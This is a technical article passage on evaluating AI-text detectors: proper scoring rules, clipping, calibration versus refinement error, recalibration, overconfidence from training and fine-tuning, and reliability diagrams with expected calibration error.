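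This affects whether exaggerating confidence improves a detector's result. Suppose a developer raises a group of scores from 0.99 to 0.999999. The penalty falls slightly for each AI-written text in the group and rises for each human-written one. Log loss improves only if fewer than about one text in 900 is human, whereas the Brier score improves if fewer than about one in 200 is. So if one text in 500 is human, a detector that implies one error in a million gets a better Brier score than one that implies one in a hundred, because the true proportion of AI-written texts, 0.998, is closer to 0.999999 than to 0.99. Yet the first detector understates how often it accuses an innocent writer by a factor of 2,000, while the second overstates it by a factor of five.

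Hoessly discusses a similar case at the other end of the scale. If an event has a 10% chance, the expected Brier score is 0.10 for a forecast of 0% and 0.1125 for a forecast of 25%, so the forecast that rules the event out gets the better score. The expected log loss is 0.40 for the 25% forecast and infinite for the 0% forecast.

Log loss seems the better measure for a detector whose output may go before a disciplinary panel, because the panel may well treat "99%" and "99.9999%" differently. But a single text can change it noticeably. In a test set of 1,000 texts, one human text scored 0.999999 adds 0.014 to the average log loss. If that text was actually AI-written but mislabelled, log loss penalizes the detector heavily for the evaluator's mistake. Reporting both losses takes little extra work, and a large disagreement between them is a reason to read the few texts with the worst scores.

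### Infinite losses and clipping

If a detector gives a human text a score of exactly 1, the log loss for that text is $-\ln 0$, which is infinite, and so is the average over any test set that contains the text. This penalty is partly justified, since a score of 1 means certainty and the prediction was wrong. But scores of exactly 1 often come from rounding. In 32-bit arithmetic, the sigmoid of any logit above about 17 is exactly 1, and an evaluator who copies percentages from a screen will record 1 for every score displayed as "100%".

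Software usually avoids the problem by clipping, which moves any score within a tiny distance $\varepsilon$ of 0 or 1 out to that distance. The maximum loss per text is then $-\ln\varepsilon$. According to the documentation for *sklearn.metrics.log_loss*, a function in the widely used Python library scikit-learn, the default $\varepsilon$ was $10^{-15}$ until version 1.2 and has since depended on the number format of the scores. The maximum loss per text was 34.5 under the old default and is now 36.0 for 64-bit numbers, 15.9 for 32-bit numbers and 6.9 for 16-bit numbers.

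If a detector gives only zeros and ones and is wrong about 1% of texts, its true log loss is infinite. The reported value is 0.36 if the scores are 64-bit numbers, 0.16 if they are 32-bit and 0.07 if they are 16-bit. All three look good against the balanced baseline of 0.693. The Brier score is 0.01 in every format.

Scikit-learn's developers debated clipping in *MAINT Clean up deprecations for 1.5*, a discussion of a code change. One held that not clipping is the correct behaviour, because the library should not modify the probabilities it is evaluating. Another also leaned towards returning infinity but worried that other parts of the library might rely on a finite result. The developers kept the clipping and removed the option to choose $\varepsilon$.

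The log loss of a detector with extreme scores is thus hard to interpret unless the evaluator also reports $\varepsilon$ and the number of texts whose scores hit the limit. When only the evaluator clips the scores, an overconfident detector looks better than the version people use. A developer can instead clip the scores before release, so that the product never shows more than 99.9%, and then users also see the less extreme scores.

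### The costs behind each loss

Log loss and the Brier score reward true probabilities, and Flores and colleagues explain how both can also be interpreted in terms of harm. As before, $c$ is the harm of a false accusation and $1-c$ is the harm of a missed AI text, so the best threshold for calibrated scores is $c$.

Now suppose that users set their threshold at $c$ whether or not the scores are calibrated, because they take the percentage at face value. The average harm per text is

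$$R^*(c) = c\,P(\text{human, score}\ge c)+(1-c)\,P(\text{AI, score}<c).$$

Miscalibration causes harm here. In Hand's analysis of AUC, each user got the best threshold the ranking allowed, but here the teacher with $c=0.9$ who trusts detector B from the ten-text example accuses all five human writers.

The Brier score and log loss both turn out to be averages of this harm over $c$:

$$\text{Brier score} = 2\int_0^1 R^*(c)\,dc, \qquad \text{log loss} = \int_0^1 \frac{R^*(c)}{c(1-c)}\,dc.$$

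(Flores and colleagues leave out the 2 when they state the first result, but their proof contains it.) One human text with score $s$ is enough to see why. Users flag it for every $c$ up to $s$, and each time the harm is $c$. Adding this up with equal weights gives $s^2/2$, half the text's Brier score. Dividing by $c(1-c)$ first gives

$$\int_0^s \frac{dc}{1-c} = -\ln(1-s),$$

which is its log loss. For an AI-written text the same calculation runs from $s$ up to 1.

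The Brier score therefore spreads its weight evenly over $c$, so a tenth of the weight goes to users for whom a false accusation is at least nine times as bad as a miss. Log loss spreads its weight evenly over the logarithm of the ratio between the two harms. Users who put the ratio between 10 and 100 count as much as those who put it between 100 and 1,000, and so on without end. Log loss is infinite for a human text with a score of exactly 1 because the text leads to a false accusation however serious the user thinks one is, and there are infinitely many tenfold ranges to add up.

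Flores and colleagues therefore recommend the Brier score where the trade-offs are mostly moderate and log loss where they are often extreme. They assume that the prevalence is the same in use as in testing, and that the harm of a missed positive is the same for every user.

### Restricting the range of costs

Log loss and the Brier score both use weights that are symmetric between the two kinds of error. Half of the Brier score's weight therefore falls on users who think missing an AI text is worse than accusing an innocent writer, a view few schools would hold.

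Medical statisticians had already shown that this sort of averaging can lead to choosing the wrong test. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* (Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers, 2017) describes a condition that 20% of patients have, which is fatal if missed and easy to cure if found early. One test detects 95% of the cases but raises a false alarm for half of the healthy patients. The other detects only 50% of the cases and raises a false alarm for 5% of the healthy patients. Any sensible doctor would choose the first. If a positive result counts as a probability of 1 and a negative one as 0, the Brier score is 0.41 for the first test and 0.14 for the second. Lower scores are better, so the second test ranks higher even though it misses half of the cases.

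Assel and colleagues recommend net benefit instead. It is the share of all patients who are true positives, minus $t/(1-t)$ times the share who are false positives, where $t$ is the lowest risk at which treatment is worthwhile. With $t$ at 5%, the first test has a net benefit of 0.169 and the second 0.098, so net benefit correctly ranks the first test higher.

They also give a reverse example, closer to AI detection, in which false alarms are the greater harm and 70% of cases are positive. One test catches 90% of positives and clears 80% of negatives, while a more cautious test catches 80% and clears 90%. The first has the better Brier score, but the more cautious test has the higher net benefit at a threshold of 80% (0.44 versus 0.39).

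Assel and colleagues say explicitly that they have no general quarrel with the Brier score, which they have used themselves in the early stages of building models. They object to letting it decide which test a clinic should adopt. Flores and colleagues read the problem as one of averaging over cost ratios that no clinician would find plausible, and their remedy is to average over a plausible range only. For a range from $a$ to $b$, the evaluator moves every score below $a$ up to $a$ and every score above $b$ down to $b$, does the same to the labels, and computes

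$$\frac{1}{b-a}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[(y_i-\tilde p_i)^2-(y_i-\tilde y_i)^2\right],$$

where the tildes mark the clipped values. The result is twice the average harm over the range, and with $a=0$ and $b=1$ it is the ordinary Brier score. A bounded log loss works in a similar way.

Suppose the teachers at a school think a false accusation is between 9 and 99 times as bad as a miss, so that $c$ runs from 0.9 to 0.99. A human text scored 0.5 then gets no penalty, since none of the teachers would flag it. A human text scored 0.995 gets a penalty of 1.89, and an AI-written text scored 0.5 gets 0.11, about a seventeenth as much. On this measure, detector B from the ten-text example gets 0.65 and detector A gets 0.047. A does barely better than flagging nobody, which gets 0.055, because it gives only two AI texts a score of 0.9 or more.

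The remedy works on the medical example. With a range of 5% to 20%, Flores and colleagues get 0.12 for the sensitive test and 0.18 for the specific one, which reverses the order of the ordinary Brier scores. Their table also gives a model labelled "well calibrated" a worse ordinary Brier score than a version of the same model that underestimates risk, 0.17 against 0.15. A proper score shouldn't rank them that way with a million simulated patients, and Assel and colleagues got 0.139 for the calibrated model, so the label is probably wrong, though this doesn't affect the comparison of the two tests.

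A second case uses data from real patients. Guidelines disagree about whether to offer a woman the drug tamoxifen when her risk of breast cancer reaches 1.66%, 2% or 3%. Flores and colleagues trained two versions of XGBoost, a popular tree-based classifier, one adjusted to a threshold of 2%. The adjusted version had a worse log loss over all thresholds (0.193 against 0.155) but a better one between 1.66% and 3% (0.0123 against 0.0153).

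The choice of range can cause a reversal like this, so an evaluator should fix the range before seeing any results. Bounded scores also miss some errors. They are proper but not strictly proper, because all answers below $a$ count as the same answer. With the school's range of 0.9 to 0.99, a detector could show 80% for a group of essays of which only 10% are AI-written and receive no penalty. That would be fine if teachers only looked at whether the detector's score passed the threshold. But a teacher who sees "80% AI" next to a student's name is unlikely to forget it, so a detector that displays its probabilities should also be evaluated with the full-range loss.

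### How rarely researchers report them

Flores and colleagues also looked at what researchers use in practice. They had a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, go through 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and list the measures that each paper on binary classifiers reported. Accuracy appeared in 55.8% of the relevant papers at ICML, a large machine learning conference, and in 61.3% at FAccT, which deals with fairness and accountability. At CHIL, a conference on health, 78.8% reported ROC-AUC. Proper scores such as log loss and the Brier score appeared in fewer than 15% of papers. (The paper also gives a figure of under 5%, which it explains in one place as the share for log loss and in another as the share at ICML.)

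The count is approximate. A stronger model repeated the analysis on the papers with binary classifiers and confirmed the main pattern, but people checked only a handful. In one of those, the model had listed squared error as an evaluation measure when it was arguably just the training loss. Mistakes of that kind would make proper scores look more common than they are. The survey covers classifiers in general, so it doesn't show how detector papers compare. Its results fit an odd habit that Flores and colleagues describe, in which researchers routinely train classifiers by minimising log loss, then choose between the finished models with a measure that depends on a single threshold.

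## Splitting the loss into calibration error and refinement error

A detector can have a high log loss because it can't distinguish AI-written texts from human ones, or because it distinguishes them well but outputs the wrong probabilities. The second problem is much easier to fix, since the developer can map the detector's scores to new probabilities without changing the detector.

Suppose a detector scores 1,000 texts and uses only two scores. It gives 0.99 to 500 texts, 400 of them AI-written, and 0.01 to the other 500, 50 of them AI-written. The 450 AI texts and 550 human texts form 247,500 pairs of one AI text and one human text. The AI text has the higher score in 180,000 pairs and ties in 62,500, so the AUC is 0.854, counting each tie as half. The log loss is 0.699, slightly worse than the 0.693 from scoring every text 0.5.

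Replacing 0.99 with 0.8 and 0.01 with 0.1, the true shares of AI text in the two groups, lowers the log loss to 0.413. The AUC stays at 0.854 because the order of the two scores is the same. No other pair of scores would give a lower log loss, since log loss within a group is lowest at the true frequency. The decrease of 0.287 (calculated before rounding) is the detector's calibration error, and the remaining 0.413 is its refinement error.

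### The derivation

Let $S$ be the score and $C = P(Y=1 \mid S)$ the share of AI text among texts with that score. For a group of texts with AI share $q$, the lowest achievable expected loss $e(q)$ is the entropy for log loss and $q(1-q)$ for the Brier score. Stating $p$ instead of $q$ adds an expected loss $d(p,q)$, which is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of $p$ from $q$ for log loss and $(p-q)^2$ for the Brier score.

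Texts with score $S$ have an expected loss of $e(C) + d(S,C)$. Averaging over all the scores gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{loss}] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[d(S,C)]}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[e(C)]}_{\text{refinement error}}.$$

To split the refinement error further, take the constant forecast $\pi$, whose loss over the whole set is $e(\pi)$. But within each of the original detector's score groups its loss is $e(C) + d(\pi,C)$, so $e(\pi)$ must equal the average of that sum. Rearranging gives

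$$\mathbb{E}[e(C)] = \underbrace{e(\pi)}_{\text{uncertainty}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[d(\pi,C)]}_{\text{sharpness}}.$$

Uncertainty depends only on the mix of human and AI texts. Sharpness measures how far the mix within each of the detector's groups differs from the overall mix, so it is zero if the detector's scores carry no information. The table gives the terms for the 1,000 texts.

| | Log loss | Brier score |
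|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.699 | 0.147 |
| Calibration error | 0.287 | 0.022 |
| Refinement error | 0.413 | 0.125 |
| Uncertainty | 0.688 | 0.248 |
| Sharpness | 0.275 | 0.123 |

A detector beats the constant forecast only if its sharpness exceeds its calibration error. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) gives this condition for a useful forecast. The detector here meets it by a wide margin under the Brier score but fails it under log loss. Its scores carry the same information in both cases, but log loss penalizes the 100 human texts scored at 0.99 and the 50 AI texts scored at 0.01 much more heavily.

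The decomposition comes from weather forecasting. Sanders split the Brier score into two terms in 1963, and Murphy gave the three-term version in 1973. DeGroot and Fienberg extended the decomposition in 1982 to any proper score for yes-or-no events. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proved it for proper scores with any finite number of outcomes.

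The terminology is inconsistent. Meteorologists usually call calibration error "reliability", so a high reliability term is bad, and they often call sharpness "resolution". *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) uses "sharpness" for Sanders's other term, the refinement error, where lower is better. The same paper gives a short derivation for the Brier score. The second step is the law of total variance, which splits the variance of the outcome into the variance within score groups and the variance between them.

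### Calibration error as the loss a remapping removes

Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, proved that the calibration error of a detector $f$ under any proper loss is

$$\text{loss}(f) - \min_g \text{loss}(g \circ f),$$

where $g$ ranges over all functions that turn one score into another. The best $g$ replaces each score with the share of AI text at that score, as in the example. This makes calibration error something a developer can estimate by fitting a remapping and seeing how much the loss falls.

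No remapping can therefore reduce the refinement error. A reversible remapping leaves it unchanged, and one that gives different scores the same value can increase it. When detector B from the ten-text example rounds its scores to whole percentages, the lowest log loss that an increasing remapping can reach rises from 0.139 to 0.270.

Refinement error includes the loss from giving the same score to texts with different probabilities of being AI-written. The detector described earlier gave 0.80 to a mixture of essays, 95% of which were AI-written, and posts, 65% of which were. Its log loss on those texts is 0.500, all of it refinement error. A detector that gave 0.95 to the essays and 0.65 to the posts would get 0.423, but remapping the scores can't produce that improvement because both kinds of text have the same score.

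On a finite test set, the minimum over all functions $g$ is useless, because if every text has a different score, $g$ can map each score to its text's label and make the loss zero. Evaluators therefore restrict $g$ to a family of remappings. A very flexible family overfits and makes the calibration error look too large, while a very rigid one misses some of the error.

*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) allows any remapping that never decreases, and its results on solar flares show why the split is worth making. It compares forecasts for 577 days, 30.3% of which had a flare. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecast had a slightly better Brier score than one from Trinity College Dublin, 0.184 against 0.193, but calibration error accounts for only 0.007 of the Korean score and 0.034 of the Dublin score. Remapping would lower the Korean score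 to about 0.176 and the Dublin score to about 0.159. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the remappings were fitted to the same days, but Dublin's forecast is probably the better one to develop further.

### What a high AUC does promise

If the AUC is exactly 1, every AI-written text in the test set scores above every human-written one. A remapping that sends the higher scores to 1 and the lower ones to 0 then brings the loss on that set to zero. (Using it on new texts would be reckless, because a single error would make the log loss infinite.)

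Below 1, the lowest loss depends on the slope of the ROC curve. The part of the curve that belongs to a given score rises by the share of AI texts with that score and moves right by the share of human texts with it. Its slope is therefore the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the score is among AI texts than among human ones. Bayes' theorem turns this into the odds that a text with that score is AI-written:

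$$\frac{C}{1-C} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \text{slope}.$$

For the 1,000 texts, the curve runs from (0, 0) to (0.182, 0.889) and then to (1, 1), so its two slopes are 4.89 and 0.136. The odds before seeing the score are 450 to 550, or 0.818. Multiplying each slope by these odds gives new odds of 4 and 0.111, which correspond to the probabilities 0.8 and 0.1 from the remapping. Anyone with the ROC curve and the prevalence could calculate these probabilities, but they would need the original scores to know which probability goes with which score.

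Gneiting and Vogel (2018), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves*, proved that the slope of a ROC curve never increases from left to right if and only if the share of AI text never falls as the score rises. On real test sets, the slope almost always increases somewhere, if only by chance. The remedy is to replace the curve with its convex hull, the line a string would follow if stretched over the curve from corner to corner. Statisticians also call it the concave hull because the line is concave.

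In the ten-text example, the fifth and sixth texts are in the wrong order, which leaves a notch in the staircase. The hull cuts across the notch and runs through (0, 0), (0, 0.8), (0.2, 1) and (1, 1). Its three segments have slopes of infinity, 1 and 0. With equal numbers of human and AI texts, these slopes correspond to probabilities of 1 for the top four texts, 0.5 for the next two and 0 for the rest.

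The best non-decreasing remapping gives these same probabilities. Berta, Bach and Jordan (2023), in *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression*, proved that the ROC curve after such a remapping is always the hull of the original curve. Here the AUC rises slightly, from 0.96 to 0.98, because the fifth and sixth texts now tie. After the remapping, detectors A and B both have a log loss of 0.139, so about 1.93 of B's original 2.07 was calibration error. The same subtraction would give A a calibration error of 0.13, but with ten texts much of that could be overfitting.

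The lowest loss that a non-decreasing remapping can reach follows directly from the hull. If segment $k$ rises by $t_k$ and moves right by $f_k$, it contains a share $w_k = \pi t_k + (1-\pi) f_k$ of all texts, and a share $c_k = \pi t_k / w_k$ of those are AI-written. The lowest loss is then

$$\sum_k w_k\, e(c_k).$$

The AUC doesn't appear in this formula, and detectors with the same AUC can have quite different log losses. Each detector in the table below gives every text one of two scores and has an AUC of 0.9. The last two columns give the lowest log loss each detector can reach when 50% or 5% of texts are AI-written.

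| AI texts given the higher score | Human texts given the higher score | Lowest loss, 50% AI | Lowest loss, 5% AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.325 | 0.119 |
| 80% | 0% | 0.270 | 0.056 |
| 100% | 20% | 0.270 | 0.123 |

At 5% prevalence, the detector that never gives a human text the higher score can reach less than half the loss of either of the other two. Prevalence can also change the ranking. The detector in the last row has a lower loss than the one in the first row on a balanced set, but a slightly higher loss when AI text is rare.

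Two different hulls with the same area always cross. If one hull lies on or above another everywhere, the results of Dimitriadis and colleagues imply that its detector has no higher loss under any proper scoring rule, once both detectors are calibrated. If the hulls cross, which detector has the lower loss can depend on the scoring rule. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) reports this for thunderstorm forecasts in parts of Australia, where the ranking by discrimination changed with the scoring rule. So a high AUC is good evidence that a detector's scores are worth recalibrating, but it doesn't determine the log loss after recalibration.

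### How training separates the two errors

Training on log loss penalises both errors, but much calibration error still survives. This problem arises once the detector classifies all its training texts correctly. Suppose it gives every AI text in the training set a logit of 3 and every human text a logit of −3, or scores of about 0.95 and 0.05. Its training loss is 0.049. Doubling every logit cuts that to 0.002, and doubling again cuts it further, so training keeps pushing the scores towards 0 and 1.

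Now suppose that on new texts 5% of the positive logits and 5% of the negative logits have the wrong sign. With logits of ±3, the detector is almost perfectly calibrated and its log loss is 0.199. With logits of ±6, it assigns 99.8% probability to its predicted class but is still wrong 5% of the time, and its log loss is 0.302. The ranking is the same in both cases, so the whole increase in loss is calibration error.

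Berta and colleagues describe this as typical in deep learning and analyse a simple version mathematically. Two classes form Gaussian clouds of the same shape, and a linear classifier separates them. The direction of its weight vector determines how well it tells the classes apart, which they call its expertise. The vector's length determines how extreme its probabilities are, which they call its confidence. The classifier is calibrated when its confidence equals its expertise, but training doesn't guarantee this. Rescaling the vector after training removes all the calibration error without changing the refinement error.

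In their main illustration, Berta and colleagues trained an image classifier, ResNet-18, and estimated both errors after each pass through the training data (epoch). The two errors reached their minimums at different epochs. Developers commonly keep the version of a model with the lowest loss on held-out validation data, but in this run both errors were above their minimums in that version. The illustration exaggerates the effect because the researchers switched off weight decay, which restrains large weights, to make the overfitting more visible. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) describes a similar run in which accuracy stayed constant and refinement error stayed fairly flat, while calibration error accounted for the whole rise in validation loss.

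Berta and colleagues propose ignoring calibration during training and correcting it at the end. After each epoch, they fit temperature scaling, which multiplies all the logits by one number, and record the validation loss after scaling. They keep the model from the epoch where this loss is lowest. They tested the idea with two networks on three datasets of small images, training each network ten times on each dataset. The table gives the average log loss on test images. Both columns show the loss after temperature scaling, so the difference comes only from the choice of epoch.

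| Network and images | Epoch with lowest validation loss | Epoch with lowest loss after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.161 | 0.154 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1.015 | 0.983 |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 0.120 | 0.119 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.123 | 0.120 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.798 | 0.771 |
| WideResNet, SVHN | 0.109 | 0.109 |

The gains are around 2% to 4% on the two CIFAR sets and close to zero on SVHN. On CIFAR-100, the Brier score and accuracy hardly changed. The researchers also tried three kinds of model on 196 tabular datasets. The method helped on most of the 65 datasets with at least 10,000 rows, but results on smaller ones were noisy because a small validation set is easy to overfit. In the Gaussian model, the predicted gain was 2% in one worked case and up to 25% where the two minima were far apart. In that model, calibration error usually reached its minimum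 first when most features were equally informative, and refinement error did when a few good features were mixed with many poor ones.

None of these tests involved text detectors, and a developer who currently does no recalibration would probably gain more from adding it than from choosing a better epoch. But the tests are relevant to the practice of choosing a detector's final version by AUC. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026), which also trains for refinement first and calibration second, uses AUC as a proxy for refinement. On the larger tables, Berta and colleagues found that choosing epochs by AUC gave one of the three models, RealMLP, a worse log loss than choosing them by log loss, even after temperature scaling.

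*Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) proposes preventing the overconfidence instead. The researchers found that the average gap between confidence and accuracy was smallest early in training for two image networks and for Llama3-8B, a language model, fine-tuned on science questions. Further training widened the gap and improved accuracy only slightly. ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 was best calibrated at epoch 60 of 200. The researchers divided the images by the network's confidence at that epoch and found that, with further training, its confidence on the doubtful images gradually rose almost to the level of the clear ones. Labels that put all the probability on one class push the network towards full confidence on every example, however ambiguous.

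Their method keeps a frozen copy of the early network and penalises the final network when its predictions differ from the copy's. One argument for doing this during training is that remappings fitted afterwards tend to work poorly when the data change. But Berta and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which changes to the training loss improved calibration, and the advantage disappeared once the researchers recalibrated the models.

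### Why fine-tuning can undo calibration

Overconfident networks became a well-known problem in 2017, when Guo, Pleiss and colleagues reported that deep networks of the time were much worse calibrated than their predecessors. They also noticed that networks began to overfit on log loss before they did on accuracy. Berta and colleagues recount later research which found that large models pre-trained in a single pass over their data are often well calibrated. A model that sees each example only once can memorise little, so its confidence on training data remains a fair guide to new data. Fine-tuning usually involves several passes over a much smaller dataset, which makes overfitting more likely again.

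Repetition may not be the only cause. *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning a language model on material it already knew tended to make it overconfident, while new material helped calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) summarises earlier evidence that fine-tuning a pre-trained model into an assistant, using examples and human preferences, significantly degrades the calibration of its next-token probabilities. This matters for detectors that prompt an assistant and compare its next-token probabilities for "HUMAN" and "AI".

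The damage can be large. In one setting in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026), standard fine-tuning raised the Brier score of a model's stated confidence by 14.7 points on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A gentler training method still raised it by 9.1 points. The effect is also erratic. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) compared twelve ways of measuring a language model's confidence, across six models and three datasets, and found that which one worked best could depend on the number of training epochs.

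A fine-tuned encoder inherits even less calibration, because its output layer is new and only the detector's training set determines how confident its scores are. If the human and AI texts in that set are easy to separate, as they tend to be when all the AI texts come from a few models, training will push the scores towards 0 and 1, even if the essays it scores later are harder to classify.

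## Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

A reliability diagram shows which of a detector's scores are too high or too low. Log loss doesn't show this, although it rises when the probabilities are wrong. In *Smooth ECE*, Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024) trace reliability diagrams to tables that meteorologists were compiling by 1920. Machine learning researchers adopted the plotted version in the 2000s, and most summarise it with a single number, the expected calibration error (ECE).

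### Building the diagram

The evaluator needs texts of known authorship and the detector's score for each. They sort the texts into bins by score, then calculate the mean score and the share of AI-written texts in each bin. Each bin becomes a point, with the mean score on the horizontal axis and the observed share on the vertical axis. As with the weather forecasts that Dawid described, the points of a calibrated detector lie on the diagonal, apart from chance variation. (Some evaluators plot the middle of the bin instead of the mean score. That can create an error where there is none: if every score between 0.9 and 1 is actually 0.99, the midpoint of 0.95 is off by 0.04.)

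Here is a made-up test of 1,000 texts with five bins. The last column gives a 95% confidence interval for the share of AI text.

| Scores | Texts | Mean score | AI-written | Observed share | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 400 | 0.05 | 40 | 0.10 | 0.07–0.13 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 50 | 0.30 | 18 | 0.36 | 0.24–0.50 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 50 | 0.50 | 26 | 0.52 | 0.39–0.65 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 100 | 0.70 | 62 | 0.62 | 0.52–0.71 |
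| 0.8 to 1 | 400 | 0.96 | 344 | 0.86 | 0.82–0.89 |

The intervals matter because a plotted point looks the same whether it represents 400 texts or 50. Only the lowest and highest bins here give clear evidence of miscalibration, since their mean scores fall outside the intervals. The 0.6 to 0.8 bin is off by 0.08, but with 100 texts that could be chance. A bar chart of the counts under the diagram makes it easier to see which points are based on few texts.

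The detector in the table is overconfident. Its low scores are too low and its high scores are too high, so the points form a line flatter than the diagonal. An underconfident detector has the opposite fault, so its line is steeper than the diagonal. Every point lies below the diagonal if the scores are all too high, and above it if they are all too low.

Changing the logits of a calibrated detector produces each of these shapes. For each of three displayed scores, the table shows what share of the texts with that score would then be AI-written.

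| Change to the logits | Score 0.1 | Score 0.5 | Score 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Doubled (overconfident) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Halved (underconfident) | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Increased by 2 (all scores too high) | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.55 |

The shifted detector in the last row is the most dangerous for a teacher. Only 12% of the texts it scores at 0.5 are AI-written, compared with half for an overconfident detector.

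Reliability diagrams often show that fine-tuned detectors are overconfident. In *Simplex-Optimized Hybrid Ensemble for Large Language Model Text Detection* (2025), a RoBERTa detector was overconfident. When it was combined with other kinds of detector in an ensemble, the ensemble's curve was closer to the diagonal.

### From the diagram to a number

ECE is the average vertical distance between the points and the diagonal, weighted by the number of texts in each bin. The maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest of those distances. If bin $m$ holds $n_m$ of the $n$ texts, with mean score $\bar p_m$ and observed share $\bar y_m$, then

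$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\left|\bar y_m-\bar p_m\right|, \qquad \mathrm{MCE} = \max_m \left|\bar y_m-\bar p_m\right|.$$

For the 1,000 texts, the ECE is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.06 + 0.05 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.08 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.072. The MCE is 0.10, the gap in the top bin.

Without bins, ECE would be the average of $|S-C|$, where $C$ is again the true share of AI text at score $S$; the binned version only approximates this average. Berta and colleagues place the unbinned form in the same family as the calibration errors inside the Brier score and log loss, but it uses the absolute gap. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, prefer to read the E in ECE as "estimated" rather than "expected".

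ECE is easy to explain, since a value of 0.072 means that the probabilities are off by about seven percentage points on average. But because ECE uses absolute values, it doesn't show the direction of the error. A detector that overstates the probability of AI by seven points everywhere gets the same ECE as one that understates it by seven points, though only the first makes innocent writers look more suspicious than they should. ECE should therefore be reported with the reliability diagram, which shows the direction.

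Maximum calibration error (MCE) is rarely useful for detectors because the smallest bin often determines it. If a bin contains only one text, with a score of 0.55, the gap between score and label is 0.45 or 0.55, however good the detector is.

### The probability of AI and confidence in the verdict

Researchers use the name ECE for two quantities. So far the score has been the probability that a text is AI-written. The other version, common for classifiers with many classes, compares the probability of the predicted class with how often that prediction is correct. Błasiok and Nakkiran call this confidence calibration. With two classes, a text scored 0.1 is treated as a prediction of "human" with 90% confidence.

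A detector can have zero ECE for confidence and still give miscalibrated probabilities that a text is AI-written. Suppose it gives a score of 0.9 to 500 texts, 400 of them AI-written, and 0.1 to another 500, all of them human-written. Its confidence in the predicted label is always 90%, and it classifies 400 + 500 = 900 of the 1,000 texts correctly, so its ECE for confidence is zero. Its ECE for the probability of AI is 0.10, because texts scored 0.9 are AI-written only 80% of the time and texts scored 0.1 never are. If a student's essay scores 0.9, the chance that an accusation would be false is one in five, twice what the score implies.

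The "human" verdicts were correct more often than their stated confidence implied, which offset the overconfidence of the "AI" verdicts. Apart from the effects of binning, the ECE for confidence cannot exceed the ECE for the probability of AI, because pooling the two kinds of verdict can cancel errors but not create them. GPTZero's explanation that 90% means being correct 90% of the time is a claim about confidence, so it could hold even if "AI" verdicts given at 90% were correct less often than that.

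### How ECE goes wrong

The earlier detector, which assigns every essay a probability of 0.2 when 20% are AI-written, has an ECE of zero. A developer who chose by ECE alone would pick it over any useful detector that is even slightly miscalibrated. Evaluations therefore need to report ECE with either a measure of discrimination or a proper scoring rule, which reflects both calibration and discrimination.

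Binning can also hide errors. Suppose 100 texts score 0.82 and 72 of them are AI-written, while another 100 score 0.88 and 98 of them are AI-written. In a bin from 0.8 to 0.9, the mean score is 0.85 and the share of AI-written texts is 170 out of 200, also 0.85, so the gap is zero. Splitting the bin at 0.85 reveals a gap of 0.10 on each side. *A Kernel-Based Conditional Two-Sample Test Using Nearest Neighbors* (2024) defines ECE without bins, which guarantees that it is zero only for a calibrated classifier, but the binned version lacks this guarantee.

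Narrower bins hide less, but they contain fewer texts, and then chance creates gaps that aren't real. Take a bin of 50 texts, all scored 0.5, for which 0.5 is exactly right. The number of AI-written texts will rarely be exactly 25, and ECE counts a surplus and a shortage alike as error. The expected gap is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,p(1-p)}{\pi n}} = \sqrt{\frac{2\times 0.25}{\pi\times 50}} \approx 0.056.$$

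Even if a detector is perfectly calibrated, the share of AI-written texts in a bin will differ from the average score by chance. For scores near 0.5, the average absolute gap is 0.018 with 500 texts in the bin and 0.006 with 5,000. Adding more bins with the same number of texts in each doesn't reduce the expected calibration error (ECE), because it averages absolute gaps, which can't cancel. A perfectly calibrated detector with evenly spread scores, tested on 500 texts in ten bins, gets an ECE of about 0.045 on average. Using 50 bins on the same texts more than doubles that, to about 0.10.

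Roelofs and colleagues measured this bias by simulation. They fitted curves to the scores of image classifiers, generated artificial data with a known true calibration error, and compared that error with the ECE. The usual method, 15 bins of equal width, was most biased for perfectly calibrated models. The bias also affected which recalibration method appeared to work best. When the researchers compared three methods on each of ten networks, the method with the lowest usual ECE matched the one favored by their best estimate of the true error for only three networks. With a less biased version of ECE, the two matched for seven.

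They also tested how much data it takes to detect miscalibration, using scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 and allowing a 5% rate of false alarms. They measured error as the square root of the average squared gap between predicted and observed rates, which gives large gaps more weight than ordinary ECE does. Detecting an error of 2% took more than 10,000 examples. With fewer than 500, they could reliably detect only errors above 10%. Many tests of detectors on particular genres use a few hundred texts, so a finding of "no significant miscalibration" from such a test is weak evidence that the detector is well calibrated.

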